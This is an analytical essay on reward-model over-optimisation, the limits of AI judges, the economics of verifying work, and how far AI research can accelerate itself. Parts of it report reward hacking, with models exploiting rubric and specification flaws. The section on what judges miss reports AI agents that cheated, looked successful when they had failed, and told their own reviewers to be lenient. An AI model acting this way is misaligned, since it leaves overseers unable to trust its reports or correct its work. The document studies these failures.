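In both experiments, the judge's scores stopped being a reliable measure of quality partway through training. The planning model's grades for its own plans rose throughout, but grades from a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped keeping up at about step 120. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

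This is over-optimisation, in which a model goes on raising a proxy after doing so has stopped improving the real thing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to track "true" quality. Under reinforcement learning, the results fitted

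true quality = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from those the starting model would give. Quality is measured relative to the starting model. α reflects how much the early training helps, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log *d*, which reaches zero at

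*d* = e^(α/β − 1)

At that point, true quality equals β*d*.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at *d* ≈ 2.72, a divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. By *d* ≈ 7.39, the gain is gone, and further training leaves the model worse than when it started. A better judge with β = 0.4 moves the peak to *d* ≈ 4.48 and raises the gain to 1.79, nearly a third more. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did have a lower β, with α almost unchanged. So a better judge allows longer training and a better result, but quality still peaks as long as β is above zero.

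Random errors alone would not produce this fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. The fall must come from other kinds of errors, such as ones the model can learn to exploit. Experiments with faulty verifiers for arithmetic supported the same conclusion.

Later work supports the shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but that a simple quadratic in *d* fits about as well.

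*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data as a variable. In its analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the divergence allowed. If data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests when to stop optimising, because letting *K* grow much beyond log *M* risks over-optimisation without raising the achievable gain. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very closely. But in these experiments too, a large reward model supplied the "true" scores, and nobody has shown that the same curves describe human verdicts on difficult work.

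These laws assume a fixed judge, so several newer methods keep changing what the judge rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for a model to score well by using a fixed template. The staged criteria in the fiction experiment serve the same purpose, and the model trained on them was still improving after 1,000 steps, while one trained on a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. But most of the benefit in fiction came from comparing stories in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to its starting version 57.5% of the time when training used a fixed rubric and scored each story separately, 69.6% when it used a fixed rubric and compared pairs, and 73.9% when it compared pairs using staged criteria. On HealthBench the staging mattered more, perhaps because medical criteria are concrete enough for a judge to score one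 answer at a time.

### What judges miss

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checks both against a panel of three leading models from different companies. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria. During training, the share of its newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. These results are a further reason to doubt the 31% figure, which also depended on GPT-4o-mini.

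In 36% of the 53,447 mistakes, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left out or only implied, sometimes because the judge could fill in the missing claim from context. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

A judge can also apply a bad rubric correctly. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a model-written rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital city, so an answer that adds a false statement still gets full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubrics. The trained model's answers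 had become more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something and under 9% for avoiding something, since it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

No doctors took part in that comparison, so the panel could be wrong in either case. But model judges usually favour long answers, so length bias can't easily explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones. Length bias did affect the planning experiment, where early versions of the model wrote longer and longer plans until the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

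Model judges can also give undeserved credit for style and flattery. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's reward models learn from millions of human preference judgments and can absorb biases such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The paper's method turns a reward model into a readable rubric so people can see what the model rewards.

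Models may also prefer their own writing, as they did in Epoch AI's November trials. This matters less in training when every answer in the group comes from the same model, because a general preference for that model's work raises all the scores equally and cancels out. It is a bigger problem when a model compares its work with a person's or decides whether its work is finished.

A confident write-up can mislead even a judge that is looking for problems. In an April 2026 essay on misaligned behaviour, Redwood Research describes AI reviewers that accepted claims of success when the work had failed, occasionally after being told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings were sometimes a poor guide to real progress. When an AI system launched its own reviewers, it sometimes instructed them in ways that made their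 reviews more lenient. These are one researcher's experiences, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher gives a 70% chance that such behaviour will be much rarer within a year, but expects similar problems to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is about as hard as doing the work.

Developers can reduce some of these errors by giving the judge less to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program does the scoring where it can, and the judge only has to find the relevant value in the answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports, with half the reward based on a rubric and the rest on format, citations and use of search. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards did better than either alone. These methods help with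 the checkable parts of a report, but the judge still has to decide whether the report's argument is good.

### When judging is easier than doing

A judge can help train a model only if the judge can recognise better answers than the model usually produces. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having a model write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen story above a single attempt more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. Training also helped larger models more. After training, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat its starting version 54.6% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 75.2% of the time. This is encouraging for fiction, since far more people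 can recognise a good story than write one.

In the planning experiment, much of the judge's advantage came from a rubric drawn from each paper, which the planner didn't have. The researchers tested this on a smaller, 4-billion-parameter planner, with Claude 4 Sonnet doing the final grading. The plans met 12.0% of the rubric items before training and 29.7% after training with the full method. When the training judge had only general guidelines, the figure was 20.9%, so the paper-specific rubrics accounted for about half the gain.

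These rubrics served as an answer key. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that a checker can't produce such a key from only the question and the answer it is checking. More reasoning can help a judge write better critiques or test cases, which may be enough when checking is hard mainly because it takes a lot of effort. But if a problem is still unsolved, there is no paper with the solution to extract a rubric from, so the gains on published research goals probably overstate what the same method would achieve on new ones.

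The judge's errors also need to differ from those of the model it trains. A copy of the planner graded the research plans, and it rated them as more efficient in cost and effort as training went on. Claude rated them as less efficient, and human experts preferred the trained model's plans on feasibility only 36.4% of the time. The planner had added unnecessary complexity that its copy didn't penalize.

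A judge from another company will not necessarily have different blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a weak and a strong judge, which made very different numbers of mistakes but in nearly the same mix of types. Both judges came from OpenAI and the types are broad, so this is only limited evidence that judges in general share their errors. Goel and colleagues point out that no stronger judge exists for the most capable models. The independent check then has to come from tools, experimental results or people, and people's judgment is also unreliable on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

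It is also hard to know when to stop training without an independent check. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial solution that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, whereas the weak judge's own scores did not show that training had gone on too long. A developer can use this measure to detect when a model has stopped learning from a rubric, but not to determine whether the rubric was worth learning.

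## How much valuable work can be checked cheaply

How much the flaws of model judges matter depends on how much valuable work needs a judge. Estimates of this tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a developer can score the work thousands of times in training, whether a buyer can check one delivered result, and whether a later outcome, such as profit, will show if the work was good.

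How easily work can be checked often depends on how many checks are needed and how soon. A customer can tell in seconds whether a logo appeals to them, but a developer can't ask that customer to score a million logos. An investment fund's returns eventually show how its choices turned out, but nobody can grade a choice on the day the fund makes it.

### Rating every occupation

There is no sound estimate of the share of work that people or machines can check cheaply. Most research measures something else. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 major studies of AI and work and lists their measures as exposure to AI, potential for automation, potential to help workers, and actual use.

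The closest attempt comes from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. They took 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database, and had a language model rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each one by reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a physical body, 43.9% of the total, scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how objectively someone can verify the result, how cheaply a developer can simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. A task's score is

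score = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

Digital tasks averaged 52. Among occupations, data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, and dishwashers scored zero. Verification averaged 5.2 out of 10, lower than every other feature except the variety of the work. At least a quarter of the digital tasks scored 7 or more for verification, which is at least 14% of all the tasks in the database. This is roughly the closest the data comes to measuring the share of work that can be checked, but the cut-off at 7 is arbitrary, and a simple count gives equal weight to a task that fills somebody's week and one that comes up twice a year.

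Averaging the eight features is also questionable. A task rated 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would score 87.5. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no easier to train on than one that can be simulated but not verified. But if either problem alone can stop training, the lowest rating would be a better guide than the average. Most of the features rise and fall together, so such extreme cases are probably rare.

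The verification rating also counts rubrics and model judges as ways of checking, and it allows for methods that might arrive within five years, so it is partly a forecast of how well model judges will work. Two other language models ranked the occupations almost identically, but nobody has compared the ratings with real training runs.

The index suggests that trainable work extends beyond low-paid jobs. The average score rises from 34.2 in the lowest pay decile to 42.7 in the eighth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest. Executives score lowest of any seniority level.

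### A tax preparer and a chief executive

A single score for an occupation hides large differences within it. Tax preparers score 71 on the index, while chief executives rank low for people who work mostly with information. Sorting a few typical tasks by hand gives a more mixed picture:

| Task | Can a developer score it in bulk? | Can a buyer check one result? | Does a later outcome show quality? |
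|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax preparer:** calculate the tax due | Yes, with a program | Yes, with other software | Yes, if there is an audit |
| **Tax preparer:** find income the client forgot to mention | Partly, with invented clients | Hardly, since the client forgot it too | Only if an audit finds it |
| **Tax preparer:** advise on an unclear rule | Only with a judge | Only by paying a second expert | Perhaps, years later |
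| **Chief executive:** reconcile a budget | Yes, with a program | Yes | Yes |
| **Chief executive:** choose who will run a division | No | The board can check the reasons given | Partly, but not for the candidates who lost |
| **Chief executive:** enter a new market | No | The board can check the reasons given | Yes, but years later and mixed with luck |

A program can score only some of the work in each job. Clients and shareholders tend to pay most for the tasks that are harder to score, so counting tasks probably overstates how much of the value can be checked.

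### The cost of expert grading

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) shows how much expert time it takes to grade realistic office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 mostly digital occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the work of models and professionals without being told which was which.

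Each comparison took more than an hour. With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, testing one model took 1,980 comparisons, or about one person's working year. At an hour per answer, grading a small training run that scored 256 answers at each of 100 steps would take almost 13 working years. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. That is close enough for rough testing, but a model in training could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

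Checking is also expensive for a buyer who wants just one result. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a person, but experts preferred its work only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the ones that fall short, the expected time is

model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

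The 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12-fold, or 1.39-fold if the model can try again after each failure. Even an instant and perfect model would have at most a 3.7-fold advantage if the expert still spent 109 minutes on the review.

This calculation is somewhat biased against the models because it leaves out the review that firms also give people's work. Reviewers would also get faster with practice, and a firm that trusted a model could check only a sample. But skipping review is risky, since experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

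GDPval is less informative about messier work. Its tasks came with full instructions, and none required talking to other people or using a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that benchmarks generally favour "clean", closed tasks because testers need to run them quickly and often. By then, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval, but AI's effect on the economy remained muted.

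The argument only partly fits GDPval, because people did the main grading. Its tasks were clean because they came with full instructions. Slow adoption could also explain the muted effect. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

### When production gets cheaper and checking does not

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around the cost of checking. For each task,

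cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges / expert's experience

A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while the outcome of a venture investment takes years to learn. A long wait is a burden even if the checking takes little work, because somebody remains responsible for the result in the meantime. Experience helps an expert predict outcomes, but if an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, verification costs 50% more per year of experience.

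Suppose a firm can hire a person to write a strategy memo for $200, and will pay up to $150 to have the memo checked. AI can write it for $800 and an expert can check it for $300, so the firm hires the person. After computing power doubles three times, AI can write the memo for $100, but checking it still costs $300. The memo is now in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a firm saves money by using AI whose work it can't afford to check. More work enters this zone as computing gets cheaper.

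The model contains no estimate of how much work is in this zone, and its central result follows largely from its assumptions. Computing power lowers the cost of automating but does not appear in the cost of verifying. Catalini and colleagues count any check a machine can do, such as running a unit test, as production, so only checks that need people count as verification. They do point out that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, which is a reason to doubt that AI can take over those checks too.

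Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that businesses have mostly adopted AI for work they can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code. This is what the model predicts, but AI also learned to do this work well early on.

The economist Tom Cunningham is more hopeful about machine checking. In *LLM verification* (2025), he suggests that language models may be relatively better at checking work than at producing it. He distinguishes between internal and external properties. Human judgment is the standard for internal properties, such as whether a joke is funny, so they are easy to verify. External properties, such as whether a drug works, are hard to verify because they depend on what happens in the world. GDPval's graders could say which marketing plan they preferred, but nobody ran the campaigns to see which sold more.

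Cunningham also sketches a model in which cheap checking and cheap production are worth more together than separately. Someone has some ideas and pays a fixed cost to learn each one's value. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a check costs 0.18, the best search strategy earns 0.32 on average from one idea and 0.40 from a hundred. If a check costs 0.005, it earns 0.495 from one idea and 0.90 from a hundred. The extra 99 ideas therefore add about five times as much value when checking is cheap. A firm that can't tell good proposals from bad ones will gain little from an AI that writes hundreds of them.

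AI may make a buyer's quick check less reliable. Good work has usually been polished, so buyers could use polish as a sign of quality. Now that AI makes polish easy to produce, Cunningham expects buyers to rely more on the author's reputation, unless AI also makes it easier to check quality directly.

### Training environments for most jobs

Some developers expect to train AI on nearly all office work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite press reports that OpenAI expects the whole economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", with AI learning from recordings of professionals at work. They also cite reports that Meta has begun to capture its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements. Startups build virtual offices where AI can practise a job using an inbox, a chat program and a browser. Recordings don't show whether people did the work well, so someone still has to judge that.

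Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues against forecasting from the tasks AI can already do. In an influential 2013 paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would do best at work with measurable, easily evaluated success criteria. Language models then learned many tasks that nobody could specify. This is a good reason not to treat the share of work that can be checked today as a limit on what AI can learn. But Erdil's forecasting method also takes into account how expensive it is to get reward signals for a task, so expensive checking should still slow progress.

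In November 2026, Patel said in passing that IT is 1% of the economy and that well-scoped coding is a small fraction of IT. He gave no source, but the size is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000. That implies roughly $226 billion in wages, or less than 1% of a $30 trillion economy. Patel still expects rapid progress, because he thinks AI research has good measurable proxies and its results will improve AI at everything else.

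A small share of the economy could also bring in a large share of AI's revenue. Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars to come mainly from fields where the best AI pays off most, such as chip design, trading and cybersecurity. They therefore reject weighting fields by their share of GDP. The best model scored only 12% on *GDPx*, their benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

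An AI trained on every task in a job might still be unable to do the job. Steve Newman, a co-creator of Google Docs, argues this in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months and could keep the whole system in their heads. The product at Newman's later company, Scalyr, took about 100 person-years. Midway through, Scalyr's largest customer left. After months of discussion, the team decided that its advantage was processing large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original product, and spent years rebuilding around it. Testing individual tasks would not have shown that the company needed to change course.

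Newman also points out that each task on a project teaches people something about the rest, and that this knowledge is lost if a separate agent does the task and then forgets what it learned. Models have since done months of useful work on large software projects, so this is less of an obstacle than it seemed. But those projects had good tests for the finished product, whereas Scalyr had to work out what its product should be.

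Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model how training might spread from one task to the next. People doing a task generate data that helps automate it, and some of that data also helps automate similar tasks. In their model, any connection between tasks, however weak, is enough to automate everything eventually, but the share left to people shrinks only as a power of time. For example, if that share is inversely proportional to time and is 40% after ten years, it will be 20% after twenty years and 10% after forty.

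### Reorganising work so that it can be checked

Firms can also change the work itself to make it easier to check. *AutomationBench* (2026) shows how this might work. It tests AI agents on office tasks in areas such as sales and marketing, modelled on workflows from users of the automation company Zapier. Every task has to change something a program can inspect, such as a customer record or a calendar entry. If a task requires judgment, the agent has to record its decision in the system so that a program can check it. However, an agent that reaches the right decision for a bad reason will still pass, and the format works poorly for questions with two defensible answers.

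Cunningham predicts that documents will come with checklists that language models have verified, showing, for instance, that a legal memo's citations are accurate or that a tax return follows each rule. This would catch many errors with little effort. But a memo can cite every case correctly and still give bad advice, and a lawyer paid to satisfy the checklist has less reason to worry about the advice.

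Badly written requirements can make a proof checker's results misleading. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs that pass the proof checker built into Dafny, a programming language. It reached a 53.9% reward on problems held back from training. But some specifications were so weak that a program could satisfy them without doing the intended job, and others gave away part of the solution. When the researchers trained on a filtered set with more faithful specifications, the reward ended at 9.7%. The filtered problems were also harder to learn from, so false successes don't explain the whole drop.

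Catalini and colleagues expect firms to settle on a "sandwich", in which people set the goals, machines do the work, and people check it and take responsibility. Some sellers may offer to pay for failures so that buyers don't have to inspect everything. This should work best where buyers discover failures soon enough to make a claim.

The arrangement could also mean fewer people can check the work. Experts learn to judge work partly by first doing routine versions of it, which firms are likely to automate. Murray cites research in which employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in AI-exposed roles. It is too early to tell whether this will leave firms short of experts, and Catalini and colleagues think deliberate practice on simulated work could replace some of the lost experience.

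## Whether AI research is checkable enough to automate itself

If AI research is easy to check, AI's weak judgment in other fields might not delay transformative AI for long, because automated researchers could find ways to improve that judgment. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt guessed that once AI matches the best human AI researchers, it could make four or five years of progress in one year. Computing power could not grow that quickly, so Greenblatt thinks five years of overall progress would take about eight years' worth of improvements in methods.

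### Scoring a training run

Progress in much of AI research can be measured with a score. Pretraining, for example, aims to lower a model's loss, the average of −log₂ *p* over the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. Better predictions give a lower loss, and a program can measure the loss quickly and with little compute on text the model has never seen.

Developers can therefore let AI practise on small versions of the job. In one of Greenblatt's examples, an AI gets eight specialised chips and has to train a model the size of GPT-2. Other tasks could include training an image classifier, turning a proposed algorithm into working code, or briefly fine-tuning a much larger model.

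Greenblatt thinks AI research suits this training better than mathematics does in some ways. A researcher trying to reach a given loss in half the time can measure partial progress, while a mathematician often can't tell how close an unfinished proof is to completion. Improvements in AI also tend to combine, whereas several unfinished proofs may add up to nothing. If ten improvements each cut the computing needed by 10%, together they cut it by about 65%, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

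AI's weakness at founding new mathematical fields may also matter less in AI research. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that mathematicians mainly want understanding, whereas AI companies want models that are cheaper to train or work better. He adds that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes somebody could have invented it two years earlier, and many researchers had already seen the value of its main component.

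This example is weaker support than it seems. If the main ingredient was available for two years and nobody used it the right way, the hard part was recognising which of many possible designs to pursue. An AI that tried thousands of designs might have found the right one without good judgment, but only if each trial took little compute and the design's advantage was visible at a small scale.

Patel raised a similar doubt in August about scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. An AI rewarded for lowering a small model's loss has no obvious reason to investigate them. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. He expects AI to lack a feel for experimental details more than deep insight. For instance, he thinks reinforcement learning on written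 reasoning could have produced interesting results even with GPT-3, if somebody had scaled it up and got many small settings right.

### Who defines the metric

Somebody has to define a metric before an AI can improve it. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discussed in late November, argues that turning vague concepts into metrics that a model can't game is most of the work of building general AI. She thinks Patel skips this work by assuming that AI will automate the data.

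Patel replies that pretraining directly optimizes loss on unseen text, so nobody has to invent a proxy for it. To measure general ability, he suggests testing how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also expects real advances to improve many metrics at once. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models now help in many fields.

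Using many different metrics makes gaming harder, since a trick that raises one score will seldom raise all of them. But Patel's metrics all have checkable answers. Research that selects for high scores on them will improve strategic or moral judgment only if the gains transfer, and experiments on transfer have had mixed results. Wu's objection is therefore fairly weak against automating pretraining research, but stronger against the hope that automated research will improve judgment in every other area.

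Data is another possible obstacle. Patel pointed out in August that developers had paid experts in many fields to put their judgment into training material, and that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. He thinks training tasks have improved mostly because developers know better which ones to build, and because AI now does much of the building. Patel countered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

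Spending figures can't settle this, but Greenblatt suggests it could help to compare a model trained with today's methods and almost no expert data to one trained with 2024's methods and a great deal of expert data. He predicts that the first model would do quite well.

### The experiments a company can run only a few times

In the April essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt asked which parts of an AI company's work are easy to check and need few new ideas. One is writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, because a program can compare it at small scale with a slow version known to be correct. Others are building well-specified internal tools and testing prompts on a benchmark that is easy to run. Very small training experiments are also easy to check, but they may need good ideas to be of much value.

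Greenblatt was unsure how easily the work of building reinforcement learning tasks and collecting data can be checked. It is hard to tell whether a training task is flawed, and nobody knows how much harm a large number of flawed tasks would do. Most other research at AI companies either takes a lot of resources to check or requires judgment to choose the idea, set up the experiment and interpret the result. Greenblatt therefore expected that superb performance on the easily checked parts alone would speed up research moderately, until companies ran into some other limit.

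Experiments close to the size of a company's largest models are the hardest case. Companies can run only a few of them, and Greenblatt says they have been important to progress. Even efficiency improvements to large training runs are hard to check, because some also affect the quality of the finished model, and finding out takes another expensive run. An AI that used such runs better than the best human researchers would need research taste at least as good as theirs. In April, Greenblatt thought this was at least several years away.

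Companies can reduce the number of hard decisions by keeping their flagship models small, which lowers quality somewhat, and by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Greenblatt thinks AI could learn to find the subtle bugs that spoil large runs if developers planted bugs in working training code and rewarded the AI for pointing them out.

An AI may not need excellent research taste to be very useful. Greenblatt thinks a lot of progress comes from fairly routine research, so extremely fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a great deal. People would still supply ideas and some of the judgment, while AI ran large parts of a project alone.

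### How much one slow part holds back the rest

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a way to calculate the effect of whatever AI can't speed up. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 70 days' worth of it 20 times faster. Those 70 days shrink to 3.5, but the other 30 remain, so the project takes 33.5 days and runs about 3 times faster. The result depends heavily on the share of work that AI speeds up:

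| Share of work AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 20 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

If AI does 70% of the work 20 times faster, the work as a whole goes 3.0 times faster. Making the AI instant would raise that overall speed-up only to 3.3. Extending the 20-fold AI to 90% of the work would raise it from 3.0 to more than double that. A company whose AI already codes very quickly would therefore gain much more from making it passable at tasks that need judgment than from making it code faster.

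John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said in a September discussion hosted by Patel that even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive. He said work piles up wherever the model has worse judgment or can't check itself.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raised the same objection to *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI soon takes over AI research. A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, acknowledges that the essay misunderstood the scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" but still calls very high speed-ups hard to believe. If that term means an AI that beats people at every part of research, no slow human part remains once it arrives. But the question then becomes how long the last and hardest parts will take to automate.

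Amdahl's law also assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, but researchers can often trade one kind for another. Suppose the researchers in the 100-day project double the amount of experimental work, and the extra results save them 10 days of difficult decisions. The experimental work grows from 70 days to 140, but AI does it in 7, and the decisions take 20. The project finishes in 27 days instead of 100, which is 3.7 times faster.

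Economists often use a Cobb–Douglas function, which lets one kind of work substitute for another much more freely. With the same shares, it gives a speed-up of 20^0.7, or about 8.1, and has no ceiling as AI gets faster. AI research probably falls between the two formulas. A thousand small experiments can replace a good deal of intuition about which method works best in small models, but they can't reveal a problem that appears only in large ones.

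The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which people still set the direction of research and a company of 100 does the work of 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, this thousandfold gain per person would be possible only if setting the direction made up no more than 0.1% of the original work.

### What Anthropic's figures show

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes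 about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

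Outsiders can't fully check this result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part most relevant to whether judgment limits research. The index also consists mainly of tasks with clear answers, so it can show that research became faster without showing that the resulting models have better judgment.

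If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that, since they also depend on computing power. Greenblatt gives a rough formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

One third of progress comes from larger training runs. Labour speed means how much faster everyone at the company thinks, codes and holds meetings. Speeding everyone up by a given multiple helps more than hiring that multiple of people. If labour runs 4 times faster and computing stays the same, research runs about 2.15 times faster and overall progress about 1.75 times faster. Doubling the overall rate of progress requires labour to run about 5.3 times faster.

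In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) does a similar calculation for METR's result and gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

Combining these estimates with Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on the size of the judgment bottleneck. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, this requires a labour speed-up of about 3.7, so at most 27% of the researchers' work can still be going at its old speed. Either hard judgment calls make up no more than that share, or AI has sped them up too. But if the true acceleration is only 1.3, the labour speed-up is about 2, and as much as half the work could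 still be going at its old speed. METR's estimates are uncertain enough that the bottleneck could be small or very large.

Anthropic has also published an estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed tracking this figure publicly. "Leads" is level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

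Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of AI involvement. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, "collaborates", or higher. None was at level 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement.

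If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research labour would be only 1.35 times faster. Most of any large speed-up would have to come from the much larger share where Claude collaborates. If 90% of the work ran 6 times faster and the rest did not change, labour would be 4 times faster. The levels also come from a model judging its own company's model, which is a reason for caution about the exact numbers, though general leniency would not easily explain such a steep rise in six months.

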